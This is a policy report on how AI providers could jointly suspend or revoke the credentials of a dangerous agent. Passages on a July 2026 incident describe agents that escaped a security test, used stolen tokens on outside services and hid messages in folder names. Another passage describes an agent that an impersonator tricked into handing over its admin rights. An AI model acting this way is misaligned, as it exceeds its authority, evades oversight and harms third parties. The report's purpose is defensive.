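With direct requests, each provider sends signed messages straight to the others. The Shared Signals Framework already lets pairs of companies exchange such notices. With a hub, a provider sends one request to a central organisation, which relays it to the members that may need to act. With a shared list, somebody publishes suspect credentials in a disguised form, and providers regularly check their customers' credentials against it.

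| | Direct requests | Central hub | Shared list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds, between companies that have connected | Seconds, with one extra step | Depends on how often each provider checks |
| Coverage | Only connected companies | Every member | Every member, and outsiders if the list is public |
| Privacy | Sender and recipient see the request | The hub's staff can see who is having an incident | Every reader sees every entry |
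| Single point of failure | None | The hub | The list, though old copies remain usable |
| What an attacker gains by capturing it | False requests in one company's name | Power to block requests, and to invent them if providers trust the hub alone | Power to add honest customers' keys or remove stolen ones |

If providers send revocation requests directly to each other, there is no central weak point, but the number of connections grows quickly. Connecting every pair takes 10 connections for five providers and 4,950 for 100. A hub serving 100 providers needs only 100 connections. A small ledger company could manage one connection to a hub but would probably never set up 99 to other providers.

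A shared list is slower. At the July agents' average rate, an agent could take up to 41 more actions at a provider that checks the list every 15 minutes. Anyone with a stolen key could also look it up on the list from time to time, and would learn from a new entry that somebody had noticed the theft.

A hub therefore looks like the best choice for a first version, as long as it has little power. If the original sender signs each request and every provider checks that signature, an intruder who takes over the hub can withhold requests but can't forge them. Providers would still need each other's phone numbers in case the hub fails. The hub could also keep a log so that providers can fetch requests they missed, as in the repairs in the simulation by Liu and colleagues.

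### Five providers with five different customers

None of the five providers' records identify the office agent by name. On Saturday night, the ledger company sees activity in the accountant's account, the mail company sees what looks like the office manager reading her mail, and the cloud company sees a machine and a role.

In July, keys corresponded even less closely to agents. A responder who counted the 14 leaked tokens would not have known that about 700 agents were involved. People had previously assumed one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). A request therefore has to name credentials or accounts, which providers can look up, and somebody has to work out which belong to the same agent.

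### Matching keys by fingerprint

A sender can refer to a key without revealing it by using a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same key always produces the same fingerprint, but nobody knows a practical way to calculate a long random key from its fingerprint. If all the providers use the same function, matching takes three steps:

1. The sender calculates the fingerprint of the key it has found and sends it, with the issuer's name if it knows it.
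2. The issuer looks for that fingerprint among those of its own valid keys.
3. If the issuer finds a match, it knows which key and account to act on. If not, it has learned nothing about the key.

A sender who can't tell which company issued a key can safely send the key's fingerprint to all the companies, because only the issuer and anyone who already has a copy of the key can match the fingerprint to it.

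This works only for keys that nobody can guess. An attacker who sees a fingerprint can try possible keys until one produces it. The table is based on ten billion guesses a second, which a good graphics card can achieve.

| Secret | Possibilities | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Six-digit login code | 1 million | A ten-thousandth of a second |
| Password from a list of a billion common ones | 1 billion | 0.1 seconds |
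| Eight random lower-case letters and digits | 2.8 trillion | 5 minutes |
| Random 128-bit key | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²¹ years |

Providers can therefore share fingerprints of API keys and tokens that issuers generate at random, but should never share fingerprints of passwords or login codes. Hashing doesn't hide an email address either, because an attacker can hash a list of known addresses and look for a match. It doesn't hide an IPv4 address because there are only about 4.3 billion to try. Cryptographic methods let two companies find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. These methods would suit account names better than hashing, but both companies have to take part in every comparison.

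Issuers would also have to save a fingerprint in the common format when they create each key, because many don't keep their customers' keys in readable form, and those that store a hash may have calculated it differently. For older keys, an issuer could calculate the fingerprint the next time a customer sends the key with a request. An active agent uses its keys constantly, so its issuers would soon have the fingerprints.

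Fingerprints would be especially useful after a theft from a company that holds other companies' keys. Kolhe (2026) describes such a case in *When Your Agent Crosses Multiple Independent Systems, Who Vouches for It?*. The attackers who copied Salesforce records through Salesloft Drift also obtained 104 API tokens belonging to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Drift's own tokens stopped working on 20 August 2025, but nobody notified Cloudflare until 23 August. A single central step did cut off Drift's access to Salesforce for every customer, so Kolhe, who works at Okta, is only partly right to blame the lack of a protocol for coordinated revocation. Cloudflare lacked a warning during those three days, and fingerprints could have made one precise if someone had first searched the copied records for keys.

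As with GitHub's public revocation service, though, the sender must have the key, so the ledger company can't fingerprint the mail tokens.

### Identifiers and registries for agents

If all five providers recorded the same identifier for the office agent, the ledger company could send that. But it isn't obvious what the identifier should refer to. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four kinds of identity, and blocking each would have a different effect.

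| Identity | What it refers to | Effect of blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights | Every customer loses the model |
| Agent | A model's instructions, persona, tools and credentials | This set-up stops, but someone can edit it and start again |
| Workload | One running program on one machine | That copy stops and others continue |
| Delegated access | What a person or organisation has allowed | Everything under that permission stops, but access from other sources remains |

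Responders would usually want to block the agent, but its identity is easy to change. Copying is another difficulty. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies at once, and that nobody can enforce a rule of one identity per copy without tying it to particular hardware.

Standards are not close to solving this. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, regulations and guidelines, and rated only one, WIMSE/SPIFFE, as ready for use. It gives a running program a short-lived certificate that proves which program is connecting, but not what it is allowed to do or will do next. Several companies sell identity products for agents, but their formats are incompatible.

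A registry could help without a universal identifier. Before anything goes wrong, the building firm could deposit an emergency record with the hub, listing the office agent's credentials and the provider of each. The record would hold fingerprints of long-lived keys. The mail access token changes every hour, so for mail the record would instead hold a random reference number that the mail company assigned to the agent's access. The accountant would have to add the ledger key. When the ledger company reported that key's fingerprint, the hub could find the record and send each of the other providers its own entry. The ledger company would not learn which other providers the firm uses.

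The hub's staff, and anyone who broke in, would learn which firms depend on which providers. An intruder couldn't recover the keys from their fingerprints, but might try to attach another firm's credentials to a genuine request. To prevent this, the firm should sign its record, and providers should check that signature as well as the sender's.

Registration also depends on the operator's cooperation. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents under a single organisation, federated systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A hub could create a federated system by requiring its members' customers to register their agents. On the open internet, a thief will not register an agent that uses a stolen key. Even an honest operator's record will not contain credentials that the agent finds later, like the 14 tokens in July. A registry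 would help most with agents like the one at the building firm, whose operator wants to be able to stop it.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose the building firm has deposited an emergency record. At 23:00 on Saturday, an analyst on call at the ledger company sees that the office agent has entered 40 purchase orders in two hours, when it normally enters three in a weekend. The ledger company suspends the ledger key, which it can do alone, and sends this request to the hub:

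| Part of the request | Office agent's case |
|---|---|
| Verified sender | The ledger company's signature, a request number and the analyst's phone number |
| Credential fingerprints | The ledger key's fingerprint, to which the hub adds each provider's entry from the emergency record |
| Evidence | Number and times of the orders, the usual number, and a short extract from the log |
| Severity | High, because the agent is still active and suppliers may ship the goods |
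| Requested action | Suspend the agent's access and keep the logs |
| Expiry | Ignore the request if it arrives after 23:15; end the suspension at noon on Tuesday unless someone renews it |
| Acknowledgement | Within one minute, saying whether the provider found the credential |
| Confirmation of enforcement | Within ten minutes, with anything that still works |
| Reversal | The request number to quote, and who can ask for access back |

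The request number and short deadline stop an attacker from recording a genuine revocation request and resending it a month later. The evidence should be enough to justify a temporary block, but should not include the firm's invoices or mail. Severity should depend on whether the agent is still active and whether anyone can undo the harm, because an analyst can answer both questions at 23:00 without knowing why the agent is misbehaving.

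The hub should contact all the providers at the same time, so that the agent can't use one service to get back into another. It should also phone the firm's administrator rather than rely on email.

The mechanism needs to separate acknowledgement from confirmation, because acknowledging a revocation request doesn't prove that a block is in place. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues used a monitoring program that classifies each revocation as complete, partial, indeterminate or violated. A late confirmation can't erase a violation the program has already recorded.

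Providers could answer in the same terms. By 23:10, the model company reports that its suspension is complete. The mail company reports a partial result because it has suspended the refresh token, but the last access token works until 23:48. The cloud company has cut the machine's network connection, removed the role's permissions, and seen no further traffic. The certificate company reports an indeterminate result because it doesn't know whether suppliers check that the firm's certificate is still valid. The ledger company now knows to warn the suppliers directly, which it couldn't have learned if each provider had replied only "request received".

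On Monday, the administrator finds out what happened. If an outsider had copied the keys, the administrator asks the providers to revoke them and issues new ones. If the orders came from a harmless mistake in a spreadsheet, the ledger company or the administrator quotes the request number and asks the providers to restore the agent's access. Each provider should confirm the restoration too, because an agent that can read invoices but not enter them could cause new problems.

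### Why suspension should come first

A provider that receives a request on a Saturday night has to act before it can be sure that the request is right. Suspension suits this because the provider can undo it. Suppose that p is the probability that the agent is really dangerous, h is the harm it would do in an hour, and c is the hourly cost of suspending a harmless agent. If both costs last equally long, suspension is worthwhile when p × h is greater than (1 − p) × c, or

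p > c / (c + h).

If the office agent would waste $900 an hour on orders when rogue or hijacked, and suspending it needlessly would cost the firm $100 an hour, providers should suspend it when the chance that it is rogue or hijacked is above 10%. If a hospital's agent would waste $100 an hour and suspending it needlessly would cost $900 an hour, they should wait until the chance is above 90%. Permanent revocation needs stronger evidence than suspension because a false alarm would cost more, since someone would have to replace the keys.

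Suspension can itself do harm. The firm's agent stops placing real orders as well as false ones, and other agents that depend on it may stop. An intruder who finds the access blocked knows that somebody has noticed, and may hurry to use any access that still works. A block that ends automatically can also end too soon. If the ledger company had asked for only 24 hours, the agent would have started ordering again at 23:00 on Sunday, while the administrator was still offline. A longer block prevents this but does more harm if the suspension was a mistake.

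Not all providers can suspend a credential, which means blocking it without destroying it. GitHub's public service, for example, offers only permanent revocation. Issuers that can't suspend credentials would have to build a way to do so before joining the mechanism.

### How rival platforms share warnings about terrorist videos

Competing companies already have a similar arrangement for dealing with terrorist material. Facebook, YouTube and many other platforms belong to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that helps them deal with it. GIFCT began with four companies in 2017 and had 39 members at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). Anthropic and GitHub joined in 2025.

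GIFCT's database works like the shared list. When one member finds a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash, and other members compare new uploads with it. A match triggers no automatic action. The platform with the matching upload can have a person review the video and then decides what to do under its own rules. At the end of 2025, the database contained about 2.4 million hashes of roughly 408,000 distinct items.

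GIFCT's emergency procedure works more like the hub. Its members created it after a gunman live-streamed an attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019. GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework* describes the three current types of activation. The first is for attacks where the perpetrator produced a video or similar material, the second is for attackers with a large online presence but no such material, and the third is for events that are still unclear. Only the first allows members to add hashes of the attacker's material, and GIFCT's board must formally decide to activate it.

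GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists 63 activations from Christchurch to 10 November 2026, 28 of them in 2026. GIFCT doesn't activate the procedure for every attack. In 2025, members shared information about 113 violent incidents, which led to 14 activations. Only two of those opened the database to the attacker's material, compared with ten of the 28 in 2026.

Activation can take hours. After a stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, on 20 May 2025, GIFCT activated the procedure at 10:13 Eastern time the same day, according to its notice on the attack. GIFCT (2026) lists an attack in San Diego under 18 May 2026 and reports that it activated the procedure at 11:18 the next morning and kept it open for almost 46 hours. It adds that members had started sharing information before the formal activation. An agent acting at the July rate could take about 2,000 actions during a 12-hour board decision.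 Providers would have to agree on the rules beforehand and let on-call staff apply them.

The record also has weaknesses. X, one of the four founders, left in 2025 to concentrate on its own safety work, and GIFCT couldn't make it stay. Members had given feedback on only about 2% of the hashes. They mostly agreed with the labels, but that is weak evidence about the other 98%, particularly as members may have deleted the original videos and so be unable to check them. GIFCT's list of activations gives the place, date and type of each, but not how quickly platforms removed copies. In GIFCT's *Handbook on Measuring and Evaluating Incident Response Online* (2023), a working group had named the time taken to activate the procedure and the time taken to act on content as useful measures.

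Others have pressed GIFCT to involve more people in its decisions. A human rights assessment led GIFCT to add two elected companies to its board, and in November 2026 it announced a new independent advisory council. These changes affect who makes decisions but don't show whether the hashes are accurate.

Keys are technically easier to match than videos. People repost altered copies of a video, which may be one reason the database has about six hashes for each distinct item. An altered key doesn't work, so each key needs only one fingerprint. Suspending accounts is harder commercially, because a platform loses little by removing a murder video, while each suspended account belongs to a customer who may be paying for it and may be innocent. GIFCT therefore shows that rivals can agree on hashes, criteria and an emergency procedure, but not that they would let a competitor's request automatically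 interrupt a customer's business.

According to GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol*, European law enforcement authorities and governments took part in a six-part exercise in 2019 to test the original procedure, and a second test followed in Wellington that December. Providers could likewise test a revocation request before they need it.

### July 2026 with a shared mechanism

If OpenAI, Hugging Face, Modal and the companies that issued the stolen credentials had all belonged to the mechanism in July 2026, it would have shortened some delays but not the longest ones.

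| Delay in July | How long it lasted | With the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI decides to act after the alert of 27 June | About 8 days | No change, because OpenAI needed nobody else |
| Agents are active on the internet before OpenAI's next alert | 11 days 12 hours | No change, unless a request from Hugging Face led OpenAI to search its systems |
| The companies link their investigations after Hugging Face's announcement | 4 days | Possibly hours |
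| OpenAI starts stopping the runs after its alert of 19 July | 5 h 34 min | No change |
| OpenAI tells Hugging Face about stolen credentials | Within a day | Minutes, but too late to matter |
| OpenAI tells the four other services | Unknown | Minutes after finding each credential |

Somebody has to recognise an emergency before they can send a revocation request. The mechanism would not have helped on 10 July, when agents found the 14 tokens, because nobody had noticed. For the same reason, it would not have protected the storage account that the agents used. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, they found the account's credentials in a public archive of Pastebin posts at 18:14 on 9 July and used them 45 minutes later. Automated scanning might have caught that leak earlier.

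Faster requests would have been more useful once Hugging Face had recognised the attack. At 20:18 on 11 July, the agents took a key to Hugging Face's private network, and at 22:59 the next day they used it to connect the hijacked machine at Modal. Hugging Face had almost 27 hours to cancel that key, but a shared mechanism wouldn't have helped it notice the theft. On the afternoon of 12 July, the agents also obtained dozens of API keys for other companies' services. Hugging Face could have sent the keys' fingerprints to the hub in one batch and asked the issuers to suspend them, instead of going through each company's website. It would first have had to decode the agents' data to find out which keys they had taken.

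The mechanism could have helped most by leading OpenAI to notice its own agents. In its 16 July announcement, Hugging Face wrote that the attackers' software seemed to be built on a framework for security research, but that it didn't know which model they used. Through the mechanism, it could have sent every AI company a different kind of request, asking them to search their systems for the stolen credentials and check any security tests they were running. OpenAI's server had contained some of those credentials since 05:04 on 11 July.

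If OpenAI had found a match on 16 July, it could have stopped the tests about three days earlier. But a match was far from certain, because the agents had hidden messages in folder names, where an ordinary search for keys might not have looked. OpenAI would have recognised the name of its own server much more easily, if Hugging Face's investigators had found it by then.

The companies eventually discovered the connection by matching credentials by hand. An automatic comparison could have found it as soon as both companies had the credentials, but OpenAI didn't find the credentials until 20 July.

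The mechanism might have helped the other victims more. With a standard request, each of the four other services would have learned within minutes which account the agents had used, and would have had a deadline for confirming that the access had ended. The public record would then probably also show when it ended.

### What exists and what is missing

Most of the technical parts of a shared revocation mechanism already exist. Companies sign messages, compare hashes and send each other security notices, and GitHub's partners act automatically on alerts about leaked keys. Many providers can suspend an account. The emergency record would need new but ordinary software.

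Getting providers to agree is a bigger obstacle. They would need a common fingerprint format, a severity scale, deadlines for responding, and a definition of "suspended" for a self-contained token that keeps working for another hour. They would also have to settle who runs and pays for the hub, who may send requests, and who is liable for mistakes. GIFCT took two years from its founding to create an emergency procedure, and did so only after an attack had shown the need for one.

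Three parts of the mechanism still need to be invented, or at least greatly improved. No widely accepted agent identifier remains useful after someone copies or edits the agent. Companies also lack a tested way to prove to each other that a block has reached every server, since the experiments by Liu and colleagues covered only a known set of gateways. And there is no reliable way to link a dangerous agent's accounts when its operator has not registered it.

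A small group of providers could start without solving any of these. They could accept fingerprints of long random keys, suspend the keys for a fixed time and report what still works. This would cover registered agents like the building firm's and let a company that finds a batch of stolen keys warn all the issuers at once.

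## Who should be able to order a revocation, and who answers for mistakes?

A provider that suspends the office agent late on Saturday may be stopping a thief or shutting down an innocent firm's purchasing. Providers need to decide before any emergency who may order a block, on what evidence, and who pays if it was a mistake. A shared mechanism makes this more urgent, because one bad request could stop the agent at all five companies.

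### Five candidates for the authority

The credential's owner has the strongest claim to order a revocation. The building firm's administrator knows which jobs depend on the office agent, and the firm bears most of the harm if the agent is stopped needlessly. But the administrator is offline until Monday. Some owners also shouldn't be asked, such as a criminal who rents a cloud machine for an attack and so owns its credentials. And an intruder who takes over the administrator's account can lift a block as easily as the administrator can.

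The issuer can act in seconds without persuading anyone else, but it sees only its own service, where 40 purchase orders in two hours might mean a busy weekend. It also loses money by suspending a paying customer. Its right to shut out somebody else's software depends heavily on its contract. LinkedIn blocked hiQ, a company that copied data from its site, and the dispute lasted more than five years. Perez notes that LinkedIn won through its contract terms and a settlement, and that no court recognised a general right to exclude. Issuers that want to suspend agents should therefore include that right in their terms.

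A group of companies can pool evidence that no single member has. From 2008, antivirus companies, internet registries and others worked together against Conficker, a program that spread itself between computers. One participant said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A group that could compel its members would be more effective, but those members may compete with the company they are cutting off.

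A regulator can compel companies that never joined any group, and it answers to the public. In March 2019, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause. That was fast for a government, but an agent working at the July rate could take about 11,700 actions in those three days. A regulator can also stop more activity than it should. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A judge blocked the order as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", and the government issued another with the same effect. Perez reports that two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

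A court is more independent than any of these, and its orders can bind people who haven't been identified. American judges have issued emergency orders against the unknown operators of networks of hijacked computers. But somebody has to notice the harm, collect evidence and hire a lawyer before a judge can act. An order may also have limited reach abroad. Canada's Supreme Court upheld a worldwide order to remove search results, but in a different case the European Union's highest court declined to require worldwide removal.

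A block that lasts an hour can rest on weaker authority than one that lasts a month, so providers could divide the power by time:

| Block | Who orders it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension for up to an hour | One person on call at the issuer | A written trigger and a verified request or alarm |
| Suspension for up to three days | A second person at the issuer | Evidence from another source, and an attempt to phone the owner |
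| Longer suspension or permanent revocation | The owner, or the issuer under its contract | An established cause, and a chance for the owner to reply |
| Any block that the issuer refuses to impose | A regulator or court | Whatever the law requires |

The group of companies has no row because it should pass on requests and evidence, not give orders. This somewhat slows revocation when an issuer hesitates, but it keeps one captured or mistaken organisation from shutting off a customer everywhere.

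### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose providers host 10 million agent accounts, of which 100 are truly dangerous. A detector catches 99% of the dangerous agents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. All these numbers are invented. The detector raises

- 0.99 × 100 = 99 true alarms, and
- 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000 false alarms.

Only about 1% of the alarms are real, even though the detector is rarely wrong about any one agent, because harmless agents far outnumber harmful ones.

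An alarm with a 1% chance of being right justifies a suspension only if a real attack would do about 100 times as much harm per hour as a needless suspension, assuming both do harm for the same length of time. In the earlier example, the office agent's false orders did only nine times as much harm as a needless suspension, so the ledger company should investigate further before it blocks anything. The alarm alone might justify suspending an agent suspected of attacking a power station.

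The table compares three ways to improve the odds. In the second row, human reviewers confirm 95% of true alarms and 2% of false ones.

| Method | Dangerous agents blocked | Harmless agents blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Detector, then human review | 94 | 200 | 32% |
| Detector with a hundredth of the false alarms | 99 | 100 | 50% |
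| Detector used only on 1,000 accounts that another provider has reported, 100 of them dangerous | 99 | 1 | 99% |

Human review helps a great deal, although the reviewers release five dangerous agents. At ten minutes per alarm, checking 10,099 alarms takes about 1,680 hours, or a day's work for 210 people. The reviewers must also check evidence the detector didn't use, for example by phoning the owner. If they only reread the same log, they will tend to repeat the detector's mistakes.

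The last row uses the same detector, but the result is very different because one in ten of those accounts is dangerous instead of one in 100,000. This is a good argument for a shared mechanism, since a report from another company can make a weak alarm worth acting on. The report must be independent, though. If all five providers buy the same detector, a single error may trigger all five alarms. Searching only reported accounts also misses every dangerous agent that nobody has reported.

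Some mistaken blocks will still happen, but reversing them quickly limits the damage. If 10,000 harmless agents each cost their owners $100 an hour while suspended, a 61-hour block from Saturday night until noon on Tuesday costs $61 million, while a 15-minute block costs $250,000. A provider could therefore lift a block automatically if nobody confirms the alarm in time, and have reviewers start with the agents that could do the most harm. Automatic release would be reckless for an agent that is already trying to get around the block.

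### DigiCert's 24-hour deadline

A strict deadline removes the temptation to wait. In July 2024, one forced DigiCert, a large certificate company, to plan to cancel 83,267 website certificates within a day. Browsers use these certificates to confirm that they have reached the right website, so a certificate company must check that a customer controls the site's name before issuing one. DigiCert found that it had left an underscore out of a code used in some of these checks, though no impostor was known to have exploited the fault.

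The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate companies and browser makers, set the rules, which required revocation within 24 hours. Browser makers can enforce them by refusing to trust a certificate company that breaks them. A month earlier, Google had announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a DigiCert competitor, after repeated failures to comply. Private companies can make one another revoke credentials without a law requiring it, if some of them control something the others need.

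DigiCert told 6,807 customers on 29 July that their certificates would stop working the next day. Many could not replace them in time. Alegeus Technologies, which provides software for health benefit accounts, obtained a temporary order from a federal court in Utah that barred DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates. DigiCert then gave customers in exceptional circumstances, such as operators of critical infrastructure, until 3 August to replace theirs.

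Even the extended deadline was only five days after the announcement, whereas most of the leaked keys that GitGuardian confirmed in 2022 still worked years later. The deadline was effective, but it was as strict for a clerical fault with no known victims as for a theft in progress. The forum's rules also forbid certificate companies to suspend a website certificate, so DigiCert could not briefly block the certificates to find out which hospitals or payment systems depended on them. A scheme for agents should have a short deadline for suspending an agent that is causing harm and a longer one for replacing credentials that are merely defective.

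The Alegeus case also shows that a court can act within a day when the customer knows a revocation is coming. An agent's owner would usually learn of a suspension only after it had begun, so the scheme needs its own fast appeal process.

### Forged requests

Criminals have already abused a similar emergency procedure. American technology companies may give police some customer data without a court order when somebody's life is in immediate danger. Bloomberg's *Apple and Meta Gave User Data to Hackers Who Used Forged Legal Requests* (Turton, 2022) reported that both companies handed over customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in response to forged emergency requests in mid-2021. In November 2024, the FBI warned that criminals were sending fraudulent emergency requests from hacked government email accounts.

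Digital signatures stop a stranger from posing as the ledger company, but not an intruder who has taken over the company's own systems, just as a genuine police address did not prove that a police officer was writing. The receiving provider should call the sender on a number already on file before extending a block beyond the first hour. It should also limit how many accounts one sender can have suspended in an hour, so that a single break-in cannot shut down thousands of firms.

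A provider's reply to a revocation request should reveal as little as possible, because the request may be forged. The provider can reverse a brief suspension, but it can't take back a customer's home address after giving it to a stalker. Even confirming that a credential exists could reveal to an impostor which bank or mail service the target uses. Providers should therefore reply only to an address that the requester registered in advance, and should leave out customers' personal details.

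Stop commands should never go to the agent itself. Perez describes an experiment in which a stranger changed their display name to match an agent owner's. The agent then shut itself down, deleted its files and gave the stranger its administrative privileges. A provider can control an agent's account whether or not the agent believes the command.

Some people will raise false alarms for fun or out of spite. One English railway company counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, although misuse is an offence. Unlike a passenger alarm, a revocation scheme can record who sent each request and exclude repeat offenders.

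### Rivals and governments

A competitor could misuse the scheme without forging anything. Suppose the ledger company also sells its own purchasing agent. It might report a rival's agent for "unusual activity" just before the building firm renews its contract, and the other four providers might act on the report in good faith. Even an honest ledger company may find a competitor's software more suspicious than its own. The scheme can reduce both problems by letting each provider judge the evidence itself and publishing how many of each sender's requests turned out to be wrong.

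Government pressure is harder to resist. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone. The government cited a way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and already known, though it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Full access returned on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter against the method. In late June, OpenAI also delayed a model, under protest, at the government's request.

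Whether or not the government was right about the models, customers lost access for up to 19 days with little public explanation. Giving officials a way to cut off one agent at five companies in ten minutes would be more precise, and so better, than withdrawing a model from everybody. It would also make it easier to silence a newspaper or campaign group that relies on agents. The triggers should therefore be actions, such as breaking into accounts or moving money without permission, and should exclude the opinions an agent publishes. Providers should also log requests from officials the same way they log requests from companies.

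### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, is the closest American proposal to an emergency revocation power. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account and shut the system down. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if their operator offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

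The secretary of homeland security could order such a company to act after determining that one of these incidents had occurred:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

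The last item is so broad that, read literally, it might cover the office agent if it orders materials for a purpose nobody gave it, even though the loss is tiny. The secretary would still have to respond in proportion to the incident, and suspending one account would qualify. But the secretary could give that order only to the model company, so the mail tokens, the ledger key and the rented computer would keep working.

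A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and would have to obey it in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. A mistaken order could therefore last a week before the request was resolved. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill would not compensate customers who lose service by mistake or protect complying companies from lawsuits.

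Supporters quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu argue that no law guarantees that a developer can shut down a dangerous model. That is a strong argument for requiring developers to have that ability. The emergency procedure is less convincing. Perez objects that it sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming service. It also applies only after an incident has occurred, and companies would have 15 days to report one. At the July rate, an agent could take about 58,700 actions in that time.

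The bill probably would not have covered the July break-in. It excludes incidents during "structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test with a model OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the agents reached other companies' systems. Congress could settle the question by limiting the exclusion to tests that don't affect outsiders.

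In late November, the bill was still before the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended; otherwise, someone will have to reintroduce it. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators have been working on a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Blocking a model is very different from cancelling one agent's access at several companies.

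### What existing law leaves out

Only seven of the forty laws, standards and policies that Perez surveyed contain binding requirements to stop a system. None explains fully how several companies should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when service may resume. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires makers of high-risk systems to include a way to interrupt them. A business using such a system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system poses a risk, and must tell the maker and the authorities, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

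Other countries give officials more direct powers. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. This may allow a fast response, but it is unclear which agency should lead. Vietnam's law is more complete, because developers must respond to a serious incident and the authorities can require them to suspend the system. Neither law targets companies that only supply an agent's computer or connections.

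Perez proposes an emergency power over those companies for cases of serious and imminent harm. In each order, the agency would have to name the activity to stop, give reasons, limit the effect on other users and specify who may certify that service can resume. The order would expire unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. This is a better model for revocation than the Kill Switch bill, though Perez leaves the length of the orders to lawmakers. If agents moved as fast as they did in July, the agency would need staff on duty at night, and providers would still have to suspend access themselves during the first hours.

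### A cancelled agent can still bind its owner

Revoking a credential stops computers from accepting it but doesn't automatically notify the people who have been dealing with the agent. Suppose a timber supplier has filled the office agent's orders for a year. The firm withdraws the agent's authority at 23:05 on Saturday, but the last mail token works until 23:48, and the agent emails another order at 23:40. The supplier ships the timber on Sunday and wants to be paid.

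The supplier may well have a case. In American and English law, a business can be bound by someone who reasonably appears to act for it, even after it has privately withdrawn that person's authority. This "apparent authority" generally lasts until the other side has reason to know of the withdrawal. An AI agent is not a legal person, so a court might instead treat the order as the firm's own act. Neither theory depends on whether the firm had cancelled the agent's token. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

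Government bodies have the same problem. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, warn that an agent's acts may continue to bind a department after it has withdrawn the agent's authority, and that the department must be able to show when it acted to stop them. They propose recording how long an agent keeps acting after its authority legally ends. That record would help in a dispute, but promptly notifying the supplier could prevent one. An order from a thief who copied the signing key raises different questions, such as whether the firm guarded the key carelessly.

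Providers may be sued whether or not they suspend an agent. The firm may sue the ledger company for lost business if it suspends an honest agent, although many service contracts limit what the firm can recover. People harmed by a dangerous agent may sue if the company fails to act. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. Blycha and colleagues write that the state accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The case concerns a developer's own tests, so it won't settle what a mail company owes to strangers, but it gives every provider a reason to worry about doing too little.

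A provider can also be right to stop a system but stop it unsafely. In 2013, firefighters put out a fire on a parked oil train in Quebec and left its locomotive switched off, following the railway's instructions. The air brakes slowly failed because no engine was running to supply them with air. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, and 47 people died. An agent that controls a building's heating or a patient's medicine also needs to be stopped in a safe state, and it may be that only its operator knows what that state is.

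Legal protection should therefore be narrow. A provider that suspends an account briefly, follows a written trigger and checks the sender should not owe damages for an honest mistake. It should lose that protection if it keeps the block without review, ignores evidence that the agent is harmless, or acts to hurt a competitor. The innocent customer still deserves compensation. In the invented example, 15-minute mistakes cost $250,000 across 10 million accounts, or 2.5 cents per account, which members could easily pay into a common fund. Mistakes that last until Tuesday would cost $6.10 per account, so members would have good reason to review blocks quickly.

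### Would joint revocation break competition law?

Competition law forbids many agreements between rival companies, and AI companies are already being sued over an alleged one. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and the heads of three rivals endorsed the proposal that day. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

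A request to revoke a dangerous agent's credentials affects one account for a few hours and leaves all the companies free to compete, whereas an agreement to slow development could leave every customer with fewer or later products for years. Providers can exchange evidence about the agent without discussing prices, product plans or release dates.

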